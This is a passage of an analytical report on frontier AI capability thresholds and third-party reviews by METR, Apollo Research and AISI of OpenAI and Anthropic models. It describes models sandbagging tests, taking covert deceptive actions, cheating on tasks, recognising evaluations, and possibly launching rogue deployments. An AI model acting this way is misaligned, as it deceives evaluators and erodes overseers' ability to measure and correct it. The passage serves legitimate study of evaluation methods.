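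The indicative thresholds therefore help determine when a closer look is due, and outsiders who don't know them cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped a closer look that was due. OpenAI published one threshold in the gpt-oss model card, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. It did not explain how a result on that test combines with results on the others.

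OpenAI probably breaks no explicit promise by withholding the rest. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for the decision to deploy, with redactions where necessary. It does not specifically commit OpenAI to publishing pass marks, though the reasoning is hard to follow without them.

There is a good case for using judgment instead of a rigid rule. Under a rigid rule, an inflated score on the faulty version of ProtocolQA could have led OpenAI to classify a model as High. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that no other test did. A fixed formula based on a test is of limited use if competent people disagree about whether the test should count at all.

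The threat itself is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. Judgment can lead to more caution, as it did with Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results.

METR writes that a developer would ideally publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, and suggests a compromise: the developer would update its thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could still overrule a score, but it would have to explain why the score was misleading, and readers could check whether it was finding flaws only in tests with inconvenient results.

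Pre-registering thresholds without publishing them offers much weaker protection, because outsiders can verify them only if someone independent holds a copy. The security argument for secrecy is also weak, since OpenAI already publishes its models' scores and the experts' baselines, and an attacker would learn very little more from the thresholds. Staff might be tempted to keep a model just under a public threshold, but they could also do this with an internal one.

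METR's argument is stronger, though there is no evidence that OpenAI explained away a dangerous result for gpt-oss. The retrained model fell short of the expert mark on both tests of open-ended troubleshooting, and a novice trying to make a weapon would probably need a lot of help with troubleshooting. That is a reasonable basis for finding the model below High, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said in advance that it would give these two tests so much weight.

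### OpenAI's control over the review

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it made one material edit. It had mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft when discussing how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the content of drafts confidential.

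The only material cut therefore concerned the one urgent request that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. Readers cannot tell how the draft's account of the criteria differed from the published one, but because METR disclosed the cut, they know which part of the review is incomplete.

METR publicly criticised OpenAI despite the approval requirement. METR might have had more trouble getting a harsher review approved, and the public might never have heard of it.

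### Whether OpenAI has since published its criteria

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a general rule for deciding when a model has High capability. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI repeats the clause on holistic judgment and again refers to performance levels that it sets beforehand. OpenAI says its risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons form a system that "quantifies" capabilities, but it defines the tiers entirely in words. The middle tier has the same definition as High capability in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adds examples, such as detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find online, but no test scores.

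When OpenAI announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it defines its approach to the most serious risks. The criteria would therefore most naturally belong in the framework, but the public version still dates from April 2025. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. Astra reached one in September 2026. OpenAI also explained that finding in words, saying that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

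OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but its announced plans concern other matters. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it will combine its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment, and better reflect the capabilities of future models. It mentions involving outside organisations but does not promise to publish its pass marks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also focuses on containing, testing and monitoring models.

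Some of OpenAI's later system cards may give thresholds for individual tests, as the gpt-oss card did for TroubleshootingBench. Even thresholds for every test would not meet METR's request unless OpenAI also said how many, or which ones, a model has to reach.

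## METR's review of the staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6's clearance

In the gpt-oss review, METR could not find out which results OpenAI would have counted as dangerous. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the main evidence on automated AI research was a survey of 16 employees, for which Anthropic had not set a pass mark. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

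### The threshold and the saturated tests

A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, this requires working reliably on long projects, not just doing most of the short tasks.

Anthropic had two sets of automated tests for ruling this out, since a model that failed them could hardly do the job. A model that passed needed closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one task, it made the code that trains a small language model 34 times as fast, while the pass mark, set by an expert's solution, was four times as fast. It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects, and Anthropic could confidently rule the threshold out only for scores below 0.6. It fell short on some of the hardest tasks. For example, its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language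 passed 66% of the complex checks, below the pass mark of 90%.

One result also raised doubts about elicitation. On a low-level code optimisation task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40, so the change of scaffold raised the result from just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week. Anthropic took this as a sign that tools were limiting the model's performance, and wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

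Anthropic later found another fault in its set-up, a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once) even if they could handle a million. It reported the bug in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and found no reason to change its earlier conclusions.

Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because the automated tests no longer ruled anything out. There is a good case for asking staff, since the threshold concerns a whole job and the tests covered only the parts a computer can score. Researchers who work with a model can see whether it copes with a vague, week-long project. In the survey, they reported that Opus 4.6 had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

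Anthropic also examined how its staff used Claude Code, its programming tool, and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. When the threshold is full automation, such failures are arguably better evidence than forecasts. But Anthropic described this work as preliminary and gave no figures.

### The margin in the question

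The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tooling. The question therefore included an elicitation margin, made up of a time gap and an assumption about future tools. If the model could not yet do the job but could after a few weeks of engineering, respondents were supposed to say so.

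The policy at the time allowed six months of improvements between full rounds of testing, so the margin covered only half of the longest gap. The margin was also vague. Each respondent had to decide what "modest" improvements meant and then guess what they would achieve, and few would have guessed that one new scaffold could more than double a score.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on its heaviest users, and in one of them none of seven researchers thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher's work. For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate how much of the company's research the model could take over. But it acknowledged that people need substantial experience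 with a model to judge it.

Inexperience seems the worse problem for an elicitation margin, because the results the best users get from a model today are a good guide to what everyone else will get from it in a few months. Some respondents had also been using earlier versions of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's February Risk Report.

### How five dissenting answers became none

At first, 11 of the 16 respondents said Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. For instance, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help.

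Anthropic contacted all five directly. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, judged the model less capable. It published the original split in the system card but gave the overall result there as 0 of 16. In its summary of the survey in the Risk Report later that month, Anthropic left out the split and said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold "as defined".

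That was not quite true. While METR was preparing its review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different" in the survey. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 participants had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

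The difference between 0 of 16 and 0 of 15 is tiny, but Anthropic had attributed a belief to someone who had not expressed it, and that person was one of the few whose first answer had pointed the other way. In its summary of the original review, METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

Anthropic had also left the word "modest" out of its account of the question, so readers would think that staff had ruled out a replacement even with large improvements in scaffolding. METR considered this a minor issue, but it may deserve more weight. According to the system card, some respondents felt that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher if it had sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. Staff therefore disagreed partly about how much better the tools would have to be, and "modest" was the only word in the question that indicated how much improvement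 to assume.

### Why "below 50%" cannot establish "very low"

The lowest answer a respondent could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 30% chance that the model would be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 0.1%.

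The number of people who agree does not change the estimate, because they are all judging the same thing. If 16 forecasters each say there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the best estimate is still 30%.

Answers in this format can even put two cases in the wrong order. If 13 people put the chance at 2% and three put it at 60%, the average is about 13%, less than half of the 30% in the first example. Yet this survey would have three dissenters, while the first would have none.

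METR rated this a significant issue. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would have taken Anthropic almost no effort.

The 50% line was also a poor fit for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still applied and put the burden on the company to prove that the model had not crossed the threshold. Employees' belief that a crossing was less likely than not does not prove this.

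### METR's other criticisms

METR's original review assessed the Risk Report as Anthropic had published it, and an updated version took into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion, and minor if it was very unlikely to change that conclusion. It rated no issue critical, its term for a problem likely to affect the conclusion.

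| Criticism | Severity | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Both |
| Staff are probably poorly calibrated, especially about the upper bounds of elicitation | Significant | Both |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it | Significant | Both |
| Anthropic gives no explicit argument that AI research is an early warning for other fields | Significant | Both |
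| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | Original only |
| Following up with staff could bias their answers | Minor | Both |
| The wording of the survey could encourage low estimates | Minor | Both |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Both |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Minor | Original only |

The criticism about calibration is the most serious for the elicitation margin. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper bounds of elicitation for a model they had hardly used, which the survey required them to do.

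A wider choice of percentages would not fix this, since a badly calibrated person can be just as wrong when giving an exact percentage. In the same survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. People in different jobs may have had such different experiences, but some of the spread is probably guesswork.

The survey's wording revealed what the company expected, which could easily sway an employee who was unsure. METR reports that the title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and that the opening line described the survey as a main input on whether to rule that level in or out. The table with the most important question covered capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

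Contacting the five dissenters made sense because their answers were inconsistent. But some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher. Anthropic reported no similar check on them. If a company looks for mistakes only among the worrying answers, its corrections can only make the model look safer. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

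The sample size matters less. If the 16 people had been a random sample and had all said no, as many as 17% of the staff could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). A bigger survey would narrow that range, but it would not make the staff's beliefs more accurate.

METR's two remaining criticisms concern the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, the risk was low. METR replied that AI progress could become much faster without full automation, for example if an AI system did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

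Anthropic addressed this possibility in its April card for Mythos Preview. It argued that so much talent and computing already goes into AI research that a dramatic acceleration would require either a model that could replace many senior researchers or one with extreme specialised skills in core areas. It expected staff to readily notice such skills. This is plausible, but it again relies on staff's impressions.

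Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to support it with evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also gave it private material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR was persuaded by further evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use, which had produced no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

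Anthropic could not have known in February how months of public use would turn out. A developer that depends on such evidence learns whether its margin was big enough only after releasing the model. Public reports may also be a poor guide to this risk, because AI research would probably speed up first inside the AI companies, where outsiders can't see it. METR's own tests are therefore the stronger support for its conclusion.

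METR's severity ratings also depended on this outside evidence. METR said that without the evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. So the absence of critical issues does not mean that Anthropic's own argument nearly succeeded.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. He wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 protections, but that the company's process was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

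METR had reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage in March. It sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on March 25 and both versions of this review on April 27. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

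METR published both versions of its review on May 8, before Anthropic had made the expected corrections. Those corrections would state that one respondent had never directly given an answer below 50%, and would add the word "modest". METR recommended that readers use the original version because it assessed the Risk Report as Anthropic had published it.

### Whether this was discretionary downgrading

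This was discretionary downgrading in form. Five of 16 people gave answers that could have counted against a rule-out, and Anthropic ended up counting none of them, without fixed criteria for discounting them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not set a rule-out threshold for the survey beforehand, and said only that it would broadly expect a model past the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its research areas.

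By that loose standard, however, the original answers already favoured Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic could have reported that 11 people said "unlikely" and five did not, and argued that five was too few for a model that could take over entry-level research throughout the company. The follow-ups probably did not change the decision, but they made the evidence look stronger by turning a clear majority into a unanimous result.

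There is little sign that Anthropic acted in bad faith. METR said it had no reason to expect the follow-ups had put strong pressure on employees, though it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic published the original split, disclosed the follow-ups, and told METR about the missing answer, which METR probably could not have discovered on its own. Anthropic had admitted in February that its judgment was more subjective than it would like.

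Anthropic also gained little from the finding, since it still wrote the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. That an honest company with so little at stake reported a more clear-cut result than its evidence supported suggests that the problem was the method.

A better method would not have been difficult. Anthropic could, for example, have decided beforehand to treat the model as past the threshold if more than three of the 16 put the chance above 10%. That rule would have been somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could have suspected Anthropic of choosing it to fit the answers. Anthropic could also have interviewed everyone, or asked somebody outside the company to do the interviews.

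### How Anthropic has judged later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview in April. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6. This time it published the answers without that discussion, which avoids the problem of selective follow-up.

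These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance than Anthropic's previous trend predicted, yet five of 18 staff gave worrying answers about it, about the same share as the five of 16 who initially did for Opus 4.6. The samples are small, the questions may have differed, and staff may have come to understand the threshold better. But if a large jump in ability barely affects the answers, the survey poorly measures how close a model is to the threshold.

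By then the survey mattered less, because Anthropic had replaced the threshold. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crossed the new threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview could do neither, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic considered this an informed decision but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

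Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to give readers some idea of that basis. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of chip, and the user kept finding factual errors even after twice asking it to check its facts. Later it mistook a training run's target for the amount completed and reported that the run had finished. The examples help outsiders understand the judgment, but outsiders can't infer from them how often the model fails like this, because Anthropic chose them.

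In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 made a shorter argument, concluding that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This is reasonable, but only as reliable as the judgment about the stronger model.

The August 2026 Risk Report had a more informative measure, CoBench, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

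Unlike the survey, this gives outsiders a number they can dispute. Model 2 is 22 points below the 85% mark, and readers can ask how much of that gap better tools might close. But the mark is still Anthropic's estimate, and finding the cause of a problem is only part of research. Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so a model's score isn't the share of all such problems it can solve.

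Anthropic considers the doubling threshold an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worries most about a scenario in which AI research accelerates itself and effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a year. By Anthropic's 2024 estimate of normal growth, doubling the pace would mean roughly a thousandfold increase in a year. That is the bottom of the dangerous range, so the warning would come well before the worst cases but not before the mildest.

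Anthropic says it has not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's products, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz agreed that the models could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but found it hard to reconcile the progress he saw with a graph that implied little acceleration from AI. He also noted that many engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. Similar answers about Opus 4.6 had led to follow-up conversations.

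Models have meanwhile taken on more complete pieces of research. In August, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude autonomously trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy. Claude could use the benchmarks to measure whether its work had succeeded, which makes this research easier than the vague, week-long projects on which staff found Opus 4.6 lacking. In February, Anthropic already thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks.

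On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, rated the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human researchers and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The assessment drew on CoBench, other measures of acceleration and examples of the model's shortcomings. METR also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

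Anthropic wrote that it "continued" to rate this risk as low, although the overall rating in February was "very low". The February report used "low" in the argument and "very low" in the conclusion, so readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether Anthropic thinks the risk has risen.

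## Apollo Research and models that recognise a test

METR doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge how much a skilled user would get out of Claude Opus 4.6. Both METR and the staff assumed that the model was trying. Apollo Research studies whether models do try, and whether they act differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. There is now strong evidence that newer models often recognise tests, but still very little evidence that any of them has sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its ability, in a developer's tests of dangerous capabilities.

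### Why an ordinary margin may not cover sandbagging

Developers can base a margin on how much earlier models' scores rose with better elicitation. Those gains don't predict how far a sandbagging model's score will fall short, because the model chooses the shortfall. A model able to solve 90% of the tasks could score anything from 0% to 90%, and with a margin wide enough to cover that range, developers would have to treat almost every model as dangerous. Extra attempts don't help much, because the model can hold back on all of them.

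Apollo showed in December 2024 that models can deliberately underperform on a test. In a study of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate, it gave models arithmetic problems along with documents indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 99% when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also underperformed deliberately, but by less. A developer that acted only on scores of 50% or more would have cleared Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 34%, even though the model could answer nearly every question.

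Apollo showed the models a reason to fail, so the study does not show that they would sandbag in an ordinary test. The models it tested are also all long out of date.

### Apollo's tests of later models

Most of Apollo's later work measures "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo found such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then trained versions of its two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

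OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests may have confounded these results. The rate falls when training makes a model more honest, but also when training makes it better at recognising a test, so a lower rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Apollo next tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in 24 simulated environments. In one, the model had to take measurements and report them to an auditor. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives average covert action rates of 2.46% for GPT-5, 5.12% for o3, and 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 without the usual safety training. The o3 rate is less than half of the 13% in the other study, so these rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and are a poor guide to how often a model deceives people in ordinary use.

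The helpful-only figure raises a problem for elicitation because developers use helpful-only versions of their models to test for dangerous capabilities. If these versions are more willing to deceive, removing refusals may fix one cause of under-elicitation and introduce another. This is only a possibility, since Apollo measured covert actions in general and not low scores on capability tests.

Apollo also retracted part of its interpretation. It had found a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and its honest behaviour, but it no longer regards this as clear evidence that the awareness caused the honesty. For instance, the scenarios that look most artificial might also offer the least incentive to deceive.

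Anthropic tested more directly whether recognising tests changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found the model much better at recognising tests than its predecessors. In Anthropic's own automated audits, it said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations, it mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

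### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model's outputs so often expressed a belief that it was in a test. Anthropic published a summary, co-written by Apollo, in the model's system card. Apollo received early versions of the model on January 24 and 26, 2026. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

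This decision was sensible, because a reader who saw only "no egregious misalignment" might have concluded that the model had passed Apollo's tests, when Apollo thought the result meant almost nothing. Briefly testing early versions can reveal a serious problem that is easy to find, but it is a poor basis for ruling one out, especially when the testers have no time to build more realistic scenarios.

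AISI had three working days with another early version and did publish results. It found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research. It also measured awareness in several ways:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

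Opus 4.6 therefore mentioned tests far less often than its predecessors but was better at identifying them. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The other two measures also have a weakness, because the question may lead the model to notice something it would otherwise have ignored. Apollo saw many unprompted remarks from the same model, so the rate of such remarks evidently varies a lot with the scenario.

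Both groups tested how the model tends to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do. A model that recognises an alignment test may spoil it just by behaving well. To spoil a capability test, it would also have to underperform deliberately without being detected.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Anthropic checked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs, and a researcher reviewed the findings it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but it doesn't know what share of cases the grader detects. If the grader detects every case, zero in 1,000 means the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but if it detects only one in ten, the rate could be as high as 3%.

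Anthropic also compared versions of the model from different points in training, because a model that learned to sandbag partway through would start to do worse on some tasks. Scores dropped clearly on eight of about 200 tasks. Anthropic attributed three of the drops to refusals, two to tests that were nearly saturated and prone to cheating, and one to a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts. It had no clear explanation for the last two, which were on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. This comparison would miss sandbagging that was already present in the earliest version Anthropic tested.

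Anthropic has some protection against late sandbagging because it uses the highest score that any version of the model achieved. A model would have to hold back in every version, including the helpful-only ones, to lower that score. But Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected".

METR had done a similar check on GPT-5 the year before. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

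A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to hide things in it. METR therefore also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances in more detail. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning.

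These assurances are useful because OpenAI would have to tell a specific lie to mislead METR about them, and an outsider who can only query a model has no other way to learn how the company trained it. But METR was relying on OpenAI's word, and OpenAI could be honest and still wrong, for example if some part of the training had rewarded concealment without anybody noticing.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a model's behaviour can distort a measurement, even when the model is trying too hard rather than too little. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human expert working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating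 as success. When METR discarded the affected attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer that suspected a model of sandbagging could similarly use the model's general ability to estimate what it should score. The method would fail for a model that had jumped well ahead of the trend, which is the case a developer would most need to detect.

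GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is weak evidence against sandbagging on software tasks, because a model that was deliberately underperforming seems unlikely to cheat to raise its score. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it means that no behaviour in such a test would count as good news for a developer. METR's proposed solution is deeper access to internal systems.

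### Evaluation awareness in the sabotage reviews and Mythos 5.2

METR raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had argued that its alignment assessment found no dangerous hidden goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR (2026) agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but its main disagreement was over the assessment's sensitivity. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. As in its review of Anthropic's staff survey, METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

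Anthropic's own experiments lend some support to METR's concern. When its researchers weakened one of Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with harmful requests. Weakening the others made much less difference. The researchers found no evidence of sandbagging in a similar experiment on LAB-Bench, the test of laboratory skills. On this evidence, awareness of being tested affected the model's misaligned behaviour more than its scores, although LAB-Bench was not one of the tests that Anthropic's policy required.

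In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These were alignment tests, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the model's capability scores are too low. The model may also have considered the possibility without believing it. If it did so just as often in ordinary use, its suspicion would not help it distinguish tests from ordinary use.

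The more important question is whether awareness of a test changes what the model does. Anthropic estimated this in its own audits of Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. It found that awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed or by how much. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had published that kind of experiment for Opus 4.6. Anthropic accepts that the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

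### Whether any framework allows for sandbagging

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't appear to set a numerical margin for sandbagging in their frameworks. OpenAI comes closest by promising a conservative upper bound, but it doesn't explain how it would calculate that bound or how strongly it would have to suspect sandbagging before applying it.

A number is probably the wrong tool here. A more workable rule would bar a developer from using a test to rule out a threshold if it finds credible signs of sandbagging on that test. The developer would then need other evidence or have to apply the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's upper bound could work this way, but only if the company said beforehand which signs would trigger it.

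Developers reply that the danger lies mostly in the future. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Anthropic argued in the Opus 4.6 system card that current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating the intention. It also suspected that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests for the innocent reason that recognising a test brought its ethical principles to mind.

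Anthropic's argument was plausible for Opus 4.6, but it depends on models revealing their plans in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Each new model therefore needs its own evidence that its reasoning is still informative.

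### What outside reviewers can now see

Testing a finished model can't settle these questions, so reviewers have asked to see how companies train and use their models. In 2026 they saw much more of this than before.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. METR did not tie the exercise to any model's release, so it avoided the rush that had limited Apollo's work on Opus 4.6.

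In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed in November. Apollo's is the most relevant to sandbagging. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can see training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models, so it can inspect some of what METR had to accept on OpenAI's word in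 2025.

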